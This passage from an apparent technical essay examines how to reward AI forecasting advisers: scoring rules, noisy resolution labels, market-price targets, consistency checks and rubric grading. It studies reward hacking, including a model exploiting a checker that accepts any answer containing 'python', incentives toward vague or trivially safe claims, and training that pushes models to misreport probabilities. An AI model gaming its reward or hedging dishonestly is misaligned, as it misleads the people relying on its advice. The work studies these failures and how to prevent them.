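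Chandak and colleagues also tested forecasts of events up to 2028. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so the researchers checked them for logical contradictions. They report in the main text that training reduced one measure of inconsistency by 44%, but the detailed results in the appendix show an overall reduction of 15%. On one check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the model became 46% worse. This is weak evidence of better long-range forecasting, especially since consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

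Answers of one to three words are also very different from advice. The researchers left out long-form forecasts because "it is unclear how to grade these".

### How the zero point of a score can reward vagueness

In these experiments the developer chose the questions, so the model could only answer or fail to answer. A model giving advice also chooses what to claim, and it can word a claim so that nobody can resolve it. The developer has to decide how much reward to give such a claim, and zero seems neutral.

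Suppose the warehouse owner's adviser is 60% sure that waiting times at Rotterdam will pass a certain threshold. If it states that probability and the reward is the negative Brier score, it scores −0.16 if right and −0.36 if wrong, or −0.24 on average. If it says only that congestion "could become a concern", nobody can resolve the claim and it scores 0. When GRPO compares the two replies, the vague one has the higher score, so training makes vague replies more likely.

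Greater confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the average reward for an honest forecast is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative unless the adviser is certain. Under the OpenForesight rule, the clear forecast earns 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = +0.36, so committing to a claim beats being vague:

| Chance that the claim is true | Negative Brier score | OpenForesight rule | OpenForesight rule plus accuracy |
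|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | +0.003 | +0.05 |
| 30% | −0.21 | +0.09 | +0.39 |
| 60% | −0.24 | +0.36 | +0.96 |
| 90% | −0.09 | +0.81 | +1.71 |
| Unresolvable claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rules encourage the same probability for any given claim. The only difference is that the OpenForesight rule adds one point when the claim turns out to be true, which is enough to reverse the choice between a clear claim and a vague one. Leaving unresolvable claims out of a reply's total has the same effect as scoring them 0, so a developer can create this incentive without intending to.

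Several experiments heavily penalized missing forecasts. The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues and FutureWorld both gave the worst possible reward, −1, to a response with no readable probability. A milder penalty of −0.25, the score for answering 50%, would also remove the incentive to withhold a forecast, because an honest yes-or-no forecast scores at least that much on average. A developer could apply the same penalty to claims that nobody can resolve. But it should apply only when the claim's wording is the reason, since an adviser can't prevent events such as the closure of a statistics office.

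The OpenForesight rule creates a different problem if the adviser chooses its own claims, because training would then favor safe, obvious claims over uncertain ones that matter to the owner. The rule's average reward is *p*², so the adviser could earn 0.98 by predicting with 99% confidence that the port of Rotterdam will still be open next year.

One remedy is to reward only improvement on a reference forecast *b* that anyone could have made, such as a base rate:

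(*b* − *o*)² − (*q* − *o*)².

An honest forecast earns (*p* − *b*)² on average. The claim about the port staying open would earn almost nothing, because the reference would also be close to 99%. The 60% congestion forecast would earn 0.09 if the reference was 30%. But the developer would need a sensible reference for every claim, and a vague claim would still earn the same as a clear one on which the adviser had nothing to add. It may be simpler to fix the questions before the adviser answers, as with the five questions about the warehouse.

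### AlphaBet and forecasts on several dates

Outcomes are slow to arrive, so AlphaBet, a system by Ye and colleagues, gets several training tasks from each one. A model forecasts the same event on several dates, and the system scores every forecast against the event's outcome. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events. On each date the model searched an archive of articles available by then, read what it found and gave a probability for every possible outcome. With about four dates per event, this produced 3,965 forecasting tasks.

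The Brier score in these tests sums the errors across all options, so it runs from 0 to 2. It fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo's evaluation events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, another forecasting benchmark. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771 and 0.680, respectively. A version trained on only one date per event, with the other settings unchanged, reached 0.668 on Forecast-Dojo, so the additional dates probably account for a substantial part of the gain.

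The additional dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before an event settled, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. That is encouraging for long-range advice, though two weeks is far shorter than the years a lease lasts. The extra tasks aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than separate events would.

Ye and colleagues also examined what the model had learned. They gave the articles found by the trained and untrained models to the same readers, which were language models that couldn't search for more. The trained model's articles improved the readers' Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. Training had therefore improved the search for evidence a little and the choice of probabilities much more. The trained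 model was better by 0.035 even without articles, so part of the improvement came from better default probabilities.

In another version, the model kept notes from one date to the next. This version did slightly worse, perhaps because each date had its own reward, so writing notes that helped a later forecast earned no reward. Long-range advisers would have the same problem, since research done one year may not improve a forecast until several years later.

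A developer could ask the warehouse adviser every three months to forecast 2029 congestion, then score all the forecasts when the figure comes out. One outcome would then provide several rewards, but the developer would still have to wait until 2030 for the first one.

### Market prices as targets

If a prediction market covers the question, the developer can reward the model for matching the market's price instead of waiting for the outcome. In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025, online June 2026), Levy argues that prices make better targets than outcomes.

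Levy first simulated the problem with school math exercises whose answers lay between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a probability. One model was trained on the answers. Another was trained on random outcomes, so an answer of 70 became 100 with 70% probability and 0 otherwise, much as forecasters learn only whether an event happened. A third was rewarded only for correct formatting. After training, the first model got about 75% of the exercises right, the second 65% and the third 67.5%. On average, training on random outcomes worked slightly worse than training with no information about the answers.

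Levy then trained small models to match the current prices of the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket. After training, even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave predictions closer to the prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. When Levy instead trained models on the outcomes of resolved questions, they came to answer 50% to every question.

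This comparison favors prices more than it should. The two sets of runs used different questions and gave the models different sources of information. Levy also measured success by agreement with prices, which doesn't show that the models predicted events better. The outcome runs used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets that choice and says it weakens the outcome-based results. The other experiments in this section show that training on outcomes can work.

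The general argument for using market prices as training targets is stronger than Levy's experiment. If an event has a 60% chance, a single outcome is off by either 40 or 60 percentage points, while the price in a busy market might be off by 5. Averaging outcomes would take about 96 similar events to get as close to the true chance as that price. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, conclude that prices are better targets for events with few comparable cases, such as presidential elections, and that outcomes are better when similar events are common.

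The main objection to training a model only on market prices is that it learns the market's mistakes and isn't rewarded for correcting them. A model trained on outcomes can learn things the market has missed. Turtel and colleagues trained such a model in 2025. It was less accurate than Polymarket overall, but it made a profit of $52 on $433 of simulated bets. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

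Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. Outcomes are noisy, while prices can be consistently wrong because few people are trading, traders copy one another or they make the same mistake. A price is also a forecast of how the market will resolve, so a model trained on prices in the market on Zelenskyy's suit would have learned what traders expected UMA's voters to decide.

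Lee and colleagues therefore recommend combining outcomes with market prices. A developer could reward outcomes while penalizing forecasts that are far from the price, with a smaller penalty in markets that have few participants. An earlier system, from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, counted a forecast as correct if it was within 15 percentage points of the price and on the same side of it as the actual outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

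For questions that haven't resolved yet, Lee and colleagues suggest using a later market price in place of the outcome. If a market moves from 40% to 95% over six months, the new price is a good substitute. But there will never be a market on whether one import firm should have signed a lease. For such cases, they propose using a model's later judgment, made with information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast. They would do this even for loosely worded questions, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education.

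In the warehouse case, a model in 2028 could estimate whether holding off had been the right choice, and a developer could train on that estimate years before the lease would have ended. The model would have two years of data on rents and delays that the original adviser could only guess at. Its estimate would still be an opinion, however, and if the model came from the same family as the adviser, it might repeat the adviser's mistakes.

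## Experiments on training with wrong labels

Resolved outcomes used for training contain two kinds of noise, and more data removes only the first. The first comes from chance, when an unlikely event happens and the resolver records it correctly. The second, called *label noise*, comes from errors, when the resolver records something that didn't happen or misses something that did.

The effects of unlikely but correctly recorded outcomes average out under a proper scoring rule, but only over many questions. In Levy's simulation with math exercises, one training run on randomly drawn outcomes ended closer to the model trained on the true probabilities, while another run with different draws ended closer to the model that had learned nothing about the answers.

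Wrong records don't average out as the data grows. Suppose a clerk logs the rolls of a fair die but writes "six" for one in ten of the rolls that weren't sixes. Sixes will make up 25% of the log instead of 17%, so a model trained on it will learn 25%. Adding a million more rolls logged the same way will only bring its estimate closer to 25%.

### How wrong labels shift a forecast

Let *p* be the true chance of an event. Let *a* be the share of non-events that the resolver records as "yes", and *b* the share of events that it records as "no". A "yes" enters the record if the event happens and the resolver notices, which has probability *p*(1 − *b*), or if it doesn't happen and the resolver errs, which has probability (1 − *p*)*a*. The chance of a recorded "yes", which is the best report under a proper score, is therefore

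*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

| True chance | Learned with 5% errors each way | Learned if the resolver misses 30% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 59% | 42% |
| 90% | 86% | 63% |

Leaving those missed events out of the data would do less harm than recording them as "no", because the 60% forecast would fall to 51% instead of 42%.

The formula also keeps every forecast between *a* and 1 − *b*, which matters most for rare disasters. If an event that would ruin a firm has a 0.1% chance, and the resolver wrongly records 1% of non-events as "yes", the model learns to forecast 1.1%, eleven times the true chance. The average Brier score would barely change, but a firm deciding how much insurance to buy would get very bad advice.

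Paleka and colleagues show that when both error rates are equal, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can get a better log score by never stating extreme ones. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and 5% of the labels are flipped, the best limits are about 9% and 91%. These limits improve the average penalty of 0.55 by only about 0.005, but training would still push a model to dishonestly report less extreme probabilities than it believes.

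Ordinary tests will not reveal these errors if the test answers come from the same resolver as the training answers. If events with a 60% chance of happening are recorded as "yes" only 42% of the time, a model that predicts 42% will look perfectly calibrated, while one that predicts the true 60% will look overconfident.

### The 2026 experiments

No published experiment seems to have measured the damage from training a model on a forecasting dataset with deliberately corrupted resolutions. The direct evidence comes mostly from math and code, where a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

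If the checker's errors are random, a right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − *b* and a wrong one with probability *a*. Right answers therefore earn more on average whenever *J* = 1 − *a* − *b* is positive. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived that, under a simplified version of GRPO, the model improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems with randomly flipped rewards produced the same pattern. They concluded that as long as *J* is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result.

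In March, Zhu and Kang (2026) reported in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that they had found no safe level of label noise. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in math, entirely on its own wrong answers and reported little loss. Zhu and Kang rechecked those answers and found that 16.4% were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognize a right answer written in another form. After they removed these, training on wrong labels alone gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on clean labels. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and rose steadily to 9.8 points when all were. The 1.5-point loss could be chance, since some of the tests have only a few dozen problems, but chance is a less likely explanation for the steady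 rise.

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that people had made, which are closer to what a developer would encounter. They took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones.

In April 2026, Rahman, Shen and colleagues reported more tolerance of wrong labels in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, usually in sets of 2,048 problems. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most results stayed close to those from clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science even with 70% wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse starting at 50%.

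Another April study, *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), separated wrong labels that the model can produce from those it can't. If none of the model's attempts matches a wrong label, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. If some attempts match, training reinforces the mistake. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems with each type of label. Its average score on six math tests was 24.8 before training and changed as follows:

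| Share of labels that were wrong | Score with labels the model can't produce | Score with labels the model can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Wrong labels that the model could produce itself did more damage than the other wrong labels, whatever the share of wrong labels. When 90% of the labels were wrong, they left the model worse than before training. The two kinds of wrong label differed by less than two points when between 30% and 70% of the labels were wrong. The difference was larger on three tests outside math, where it was eight points at 70%.

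In all these studies the errors were fixed in advance or random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave the model a checker it could learn to exploit. They trained two small models on decimal arithmetic. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did a checker that rejected right answers in a certain format, since the model learned to avoid that format. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with invented results. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, because a model can open with that word and still do the arithmetic. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of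 these would happen.

### Why the findings differ

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the type of error. When a checker flips rewards at random, right answers still earn more reward on average over many attempts. But if the answer key is wrong for a problem, every attempt at that problem is graded against the same mistake. *J* is then in effect negative for that problem, and the model can learn the right method only from other problems.

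The choice of model also affects the results. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before, so some of its apparent tolerance of wrong labels may come from memory. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

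Rahman and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the Llama models were memorizing labels, right or wrong. The models reached their maximum reward quickly, often with reasoning that didn't support the answer. The researchers then trained a Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of math text and on worked solutions. After this preparation, reinforcement learning improved the model even when 70% of the labels were wrong. This is good evidence that preparation before reinforcement learning matters, at least for a small model in math.

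Some of the disagreement comes only from different standards. Zhu and Kang ask whether noise does any harm, so they count a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise as damage. The same result would pass the test Rahman and colleagues use, which is whether the model still improves.

### From mathematics to forecasting

Random errors that would only slow down a math model would permanently bias a forecasting model. In math, the right answer earns the highest average reward as long as *J* is positive. In forecasting, the model reports a number, and the number that earns the highest average reward changes as soon as *a* or *b* rises above zero. Because *J* multiplies *p* in the formula above, a positive *J* keeps forecasts in the right order but leaves them miscalibrated.

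Every wrong label on a yes-or-no forecast teaches the model something false, because the model can always move its probability toward the answer the resolver recorded. Wrong labels can be less harmful on free-form questions, such as those in OpenForesight. If the recorded answer is a wrong name that the model never guesses, the question would mostly be wasted.

Real resolvers also make more mistakes on some subjects than on others, as Kota's results on sports and companies showed. Suppose a resolver misses 30% of the company events that happen and 2% of the sports events. A model trained on its labels will forecast 42% for a company event with a 60% chance and 49% for a match with a 50% chance, so it ranks the less likely event higher. The model has learned the resolver's errors on each subject, and they will also affect its advice.

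A collapse like the one with "python" is less likely when the developer writes the questions, because the resolver never sees the forecast. It becomes more likely if the adviser chooses its own claims. Suppose an obscure permit has a 40% chance of being issued, and the resolver would miss it nine times in ten if it were. The resolver would then record "no" 96% of the time. An adviser that predicts "no permit" with 96% confidence would score 0.92 on average under the OpenForesight rule, although the claim is true only 60% of the time. Training would therefore favor claims about things that are hard to find.

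*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) comes closest to a direct test, though it varied the reward and kept the labels fixed. They trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved questions with five different proper scores, after excluding questions that they couldn't resolve unambiguously. Although all five scores favor the same forecast in theory, calibration error after training ranged from 0.043 with the log score to 0.095 with a score that concentrates on forecasts near 50%, compared with 0.110 before training. The results of a finite training run therefore don't exactly match the theory, and the wrong-label formula is better at predicting the direction of a bias than its size. A simple experiment would be to flip 5% of the labels in a similar dataset, train a model on it, and test the model on hand-checked answers.

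### Correcting the score

If the developer knows *a* and *b*, the simplest correction is to reverse the formula, replacing the trained model's forecast *r* with (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). When the resolver misses 30% of events, this turns a forecast of 42% back into 60%.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the score instead, so that an honest forecast earns the most during training. Let *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) be the ordinary scores of a forecast *q* when the event does and doesn't happen. The corrected score is

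[(1 − *a*)*S*(*q*, 1) − *b* *S*(*q*, 0)] / (1 − *a* − *b*) after a recorded "yes", and

[(1 − *b*)*S*(*q*, 0) − *a* *S*(*q*, 1)] / (1 − *a* − *b*) after a recorded "no".

If the resolver misses 30% of events, the correction leaves the Brier penalty for a 60% forecast at 0.36 after a "no" and lowers it from 0.16 to 0.074 after a "yes". If the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24, the same as with a perfect resolver. The corrected penalty has more variance, so in this example the developer needs about twice as many questions for the same precision.

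This correction is riskier with the log score. After a recorded "yes", the corrected reward in the same example is (ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*))/0.7, which grows without limit as *q* approaches 100%. Recorded "no" answers offset this on average, but a few lucky forecasts could still dominate a training run. The Brier score is safer here because it stays bounded.

Both corrections depend on good estimates of the error rates, which small checks don't provide. FutureSearch's expert found one missed event in 100 questions. If about 30 of the 100 events had happened, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. Liu and Chen show how to estimate the rates without any verified answers, by comparing how often one, two and three independent reports are "yes". But their method requires the reports' errors to be independent, and AI resolvers tend to make the same errors. The method would count shared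 errors as agreement on the truth, so its estimated error rates would be too low.

Similar corrections have a mixed record in reinforcement learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers made the checker reject certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Zhu and Kang gave the same method the true noise rates and tested it alongside four other improved algorithms on data with 50% wrong labels. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than a model trained on clean data. The correction assumes that every question has the same chance of a wrong label, which wasn't true of Zhu and Kang's data. In the example with companies and sports, correcting with the average miss rate of 16% would give 50% and 58%, still in the wrong order.

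### Correcting the labels

Yang and colleagues repair labels during training by replacing a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has been getting more common and has stayed the same over time. This raised average math scores by 3.6 points when the model couldn't produce the wrong labels and by 3.9 points when it could. But with wrong labels the model could produce, the run with repaired labels scored higher at 50% noise (41.9) than at 30% (38.7), so chance probably accounts for several points in any one comparison.

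Using this method in forecasting would be a mistake. A math problem has one right answer, so a confident model that disagrees with the label is some evidence against the label. In forecasting, an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and a model that overwrote the label each time it happened would learn that such events never happen. *Small-loss selection*, an older technique that trains only on examples the model already fits well, has the same flaw. Even in math, it cut the average score from 35.5 to 18.1 at 50% noise with labels the model could produce.

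Rechecking only the surprising labels by hand can make the bias worse, because it removes false "yes" answers that were partly offsetting the missed events. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 5% chance of happening, and the resolver misses 30% of those that happen and wrongly records 1% of the others as having happened. The record will contain about 35 true "yes" answers and 10 false ones, so the model learns a probability of about 4.5%. If a person checks every surprising "yes" and removes the false ones, the model learns 3.5%, because the 15 missed events are still recorded as unsurprising "no" answers, which nobody checks.

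*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) gives some support for dropping doubtful labels, though it tested wrong labels in the examples a model reads in its prompt, without any training. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the errors were spread evenly over the other categories and by 7.0 when they pointed to the most similar ones. A missing example lowered accuracy less than a wrong one, so the paper recommends dropping doubtful examples, provided that a person judges which ones are doubtful. Dropping examples whose labels didn't match the model's answers didn't help.

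Checking the labels again has the best record of any remedy. Gupta and Joshi found that nothing else had worked against wrong reference answers. For forecasts, the developer should recheck a random sample of both "yes" and "no" answers, with a separate sample for each subject where the resolver may behave differently. At FutureSearch's average of 13 minutes per question, 300 checks would take 65 hours. For one subject in which 30% of the events had happened, that many checks would measure a 5% miss rate to within about five percentage points.

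## Studies that grade reasoning instead of outcomes

Rechecking labels by hand helps only once the outcome is known. The outcome of a ten-year lease will come too late to train the system that advised on it, so several groups have looked for qualities a developer can score on the day the advice is given. They have tried scoring how consistent a forecaster's answers are with each other, how well the forecaster explains them, and how closely they agree with other forecasters' answers. A good substitute for outcomes should predict accuracy on questions whose outcomes are already known, but not all of these measures have been tested that way.

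### Consistency checks

If a forecaster gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance, at least one number is wrong, and a grader can tell before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures how serious such a contradiction is by treating the probabilities as a bookmaker's prices and calculating the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them.

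The bookmaker pays by the log score, so a trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *p*′ receives ln *p*′ − ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Suppose the warehouse owner's adviser gives a 60% chance that waiting times at Rotterdam will pass a threshold and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that they won't. The trader moves both prices to 50%. If waiting times pass the threshold, the trader loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 on the first question and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 on the second. If they don't, the trader gains 0.22 on the first and loses 0.18 on the second. Either way, the trader makes 0.04.

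In general, if the forecaster gives an event probability *a* and its opposite probability *b*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)],

which is zero only when *a* + *b* = 1. The researchers count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what a trader could make from 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near the ends of the scale. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they allow a profit of 0.057.

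The full set has ten checks. One rewords a question and compares the answers. Another multiplies the chance of A by the chance of B given A, and compares the result with the forecaster's chance that both will happen. The researchers applied the checks to language models from 2024, using questions from forecasting platforms and questions generated from news. They then compared each forecaster's average inconsistency with its Brier score:

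| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| A, B given A, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

(A positive number means that less consistent forecasters, or those with more errors on MMLU, were also less accurate.)

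The ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did, so much of the correlation may come from stronger models being better at everything. The check on conditional probabilities did much better, perhaps because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself on opposites or rewordings, but it fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Still, that check's correlation of 0.92 was the best of ten results on only 14 forecasters, several of which were the same model with different prompts, so it will probably be lower on new models.

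Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini related forecasting questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved. The researchers warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better, and they suggest having an adversary choose checks that the model is likely to fail. Their result is also a reason not to read much into the modest gain in consistency that Chandak and colleagues reported for forecasts up to 2028.

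### Explanation Quality Markers

Contradictions are only one sign of poor reasoning. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for many others in the explanations that people wrote for their forecasts. They listed 60 patterns, which they call *Explanation Quality Markers*, such as using statistics on past cases, oversimplifying, or claiming near-certainty. They recorded in advance whether they expected each pattern to go with more or less accurate forecasts. GPT-4o read each question, forecast and explanation, and scored every pattern 0, 1 or 2. A statistical model then combined the scores into one number.

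The main dataset was 55,463 explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Scoring all of them cost about $400. The researchers compared each forecast with the median of recent forecasts on the same question, and each forecaster with others over a season. Their four studies set the markers against different rivals:

| Study | Rival measure | Single forecasts: markers | Single forecasts: rival | Forecasters: markers | Forecasters: rival |
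|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older text analysis | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Accuracy in the previous season | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Human ratings | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Human ratings, new dataset | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

(The figures are correlations with accuracy.)

A correlation of 0.19 means that the markers account for less than 4% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts. This is partly because single outcomes are so noisy that even a forecaster's record from the previous season was no better a predictor. When averaged over at least ten questions, the markers account for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. They are therefore a weak measure of one piece of advice but could be useful for judging an adviser across many. Past accuracy was a better predictor than the markers of how well a forecaster would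 do overall, but an adviser on ten-year decisions has no such record yet.

The markers were better at finding bad forecasts than at finding excellent ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score, accuracy improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale from the lowest group to the third, but by only 0.02 from the seventh to the ninth. Extreme confidence and confirmation bias counted most against a forecast, and an explanation that matched the stated probability counted most in its favor.

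Human raters noticed many of the same patterns but weighted them badly. In the third study, they rated longer explanations higher (a correlation of 0.62), though length had almost no relation to forecast accuracy. Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence. However, the comparison favors the markers, because GPT-4o saw the probability that went with each explanation, while the raters did not and so couldn't tell whether the two matched. The markers' lead over the raters among forecasters could also be chance (*p* = 0.097), although the larger fourth study also found a lead.

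Training data about how events in 2011 to 2015 turned out might have influenced GPT-4o's scores for the explanations. The fourth study makes this less likely to be the main reason for the results. Its questions resolved in the summer of 2025, long after the model's training data ended, and the correlations fell only a little even though the researchers kept the weights from the first dataset.

It is unclear whether the markers would work on AI advisers, because people wrote the explanations and half of them were no longer than 35 words. A person in a hurry leaves out the statistics, and the markers detect that. A language model can easily mention past cases, opposing views and uncertainty in every answer, and if it does, those markers can't separate its good advice from its bad. Karvetski and colleagues also caution that their findings are correlations, and that people may write down reasons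 they thought of after choosing a number.

### Rubric rewards for forecasting agents

The markers were designed only to measure reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, by researchers mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses a similar kind of score as a training reward. The researchers first examined 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live Polymarket questions and found errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported jumps in probability. The models picked the right outcome about as often with these errors as without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes don't reveal bad reasoning. But the finding also gives a reason to doubt their remedy, because removing errors that don't affect accuracy may not improve it. The test was small and didn't measure how good the probabilities were, so it is weak evidence for either view.

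Their forecasting agent searches the web for a while and then writes a summary with its current probabilities, its evidence, what it has searched and what it should look into next. The system deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the summary. This divides a long investigation into segments. Another model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment without knowing the outcome, on five dimensions:

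- **Search:** whether the agent looked for information that could change the forecast, and stopped when more searching would add little
- **Evidence:** whether the sources are reliable and relevant, and how the agent treated unverified or repeated reports
- **Inference:** whether the agent separated facts from assumptions and considered competing scenarios
- **Probability:** whether the numbers have a defensible basis and change when the evidence does
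- **History:** whether the summary is faithful to what the agent found

Each of the five dimensions is marked out of six, with up to two points for each of three criteria. The segment's score is the average fraction of points earned across the dimensions, so marks of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 6 would give 24 out of 30, or 0.8. If the segment contains a serious violation, such as an invented fact or an event on the wrong date, the reward is −1 regardless of its marks.

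Each reward applies to the text the agent wrote in that segment, so a careless early search doesn't earn the same reward as the careful work that follows it. The researchers prove that such local rewards can reduce the noise in training without changing its average direction if a segment's reward equals how much that segment changes the expected final score. The rubric doesn't measure that change, so a thorough search that finds nothing new could get high marks without changing the expected score. The researchers show that some mismatch between the reward and the change is tolerable, but they would need to know how large it is.

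The researchers first trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to imitate good investigations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 680 questions, with rubric scores as the reward. They tried both GRPO and PPO, an older method in which a second network learns to predict the reward.

| Version of the model | Brier score, ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score, Polymarket (126 questions) |
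|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no summaries | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with summaries | not tested | 0.193 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |

The PPO version beat much larger models on both tests, though Polymarket's own prices scored 0.134. On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before the rubric rewards, and 126 questions are too few to be confident about the remaining 0.015. The gain on ForecastBench was larger.

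The researchers argue that their rubric avoids the delay and noise of outcome rewards, but they used it in every version they trained by reinforcement learning, so their results don't show a gain over training on outcomes alone. They compared segment rewards with a single rubric score for the whole investigation. On ForecastBench, segment rewards did much better with PPO (0.151 against 0.197) but hardly better with GRPO (0.176 against 0.179). The versions with segment rewards also had the summaries and the imitation stage, which could explain part of the difference.

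### Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets

Another approach scores each forecaster against other forecasters instead of grading their reasoning. Karger and colleagues recommend *reciprocal scoring* for questions that nobody can resolve in time, such as what a policy would achieve if it took effect immediately. Skilled forecasters work in separate panels, and each member predicts the other panel's median forecast. A proper scoring rule compares the prediction with that median, which is available as soon as the panels finish.

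If the other panel's median is *m*, the penalty (*q* − *m*)² is lowest on average when *q* is the value the forecaster expects *m* to have. That value equals the forecaster's honest probability only if the forecaster expects the other panel to reach the same number on average. A forecaster with private knowledge has reason not to expect that. Suppose a forecaster has heard about an unannounced new terminal at Rotterdam and puts the chance of worse congestion at 30%. If the other panel hasn't heard and will probably say 60%, the forecaster's best answer is 60%, and the news about the terminal never reaches the owner. In a 2021 experiment on questions that did resolve, Karger and other colleagues found that people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on outcomes, but the experiment didn't test cases where one forecaster knows much more than the rest.

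Srinivasan, Karger and Chen designed *self-resolving prediction markets* to draw out private knowledge. Forecasters report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report there is some chance that the market closes. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and most of the earlier forecasters receive a score for how well they predicted it. If the final forecast is *r*, a forecaster who said *q* gets

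*r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*),

plus a constant. On average this is highest when *q* equals the expected value of *r*. The final forecaster has seen what everyone else reported and adds new evidence. A forecaster who believes 30% should therefore expect *r* to average 30%, because anyone who expected the later evidence to raise the figure would already believe a higher one. The forecaster with news about the terminal now has a reason to say 30%, since later forecasters will learn from that report.

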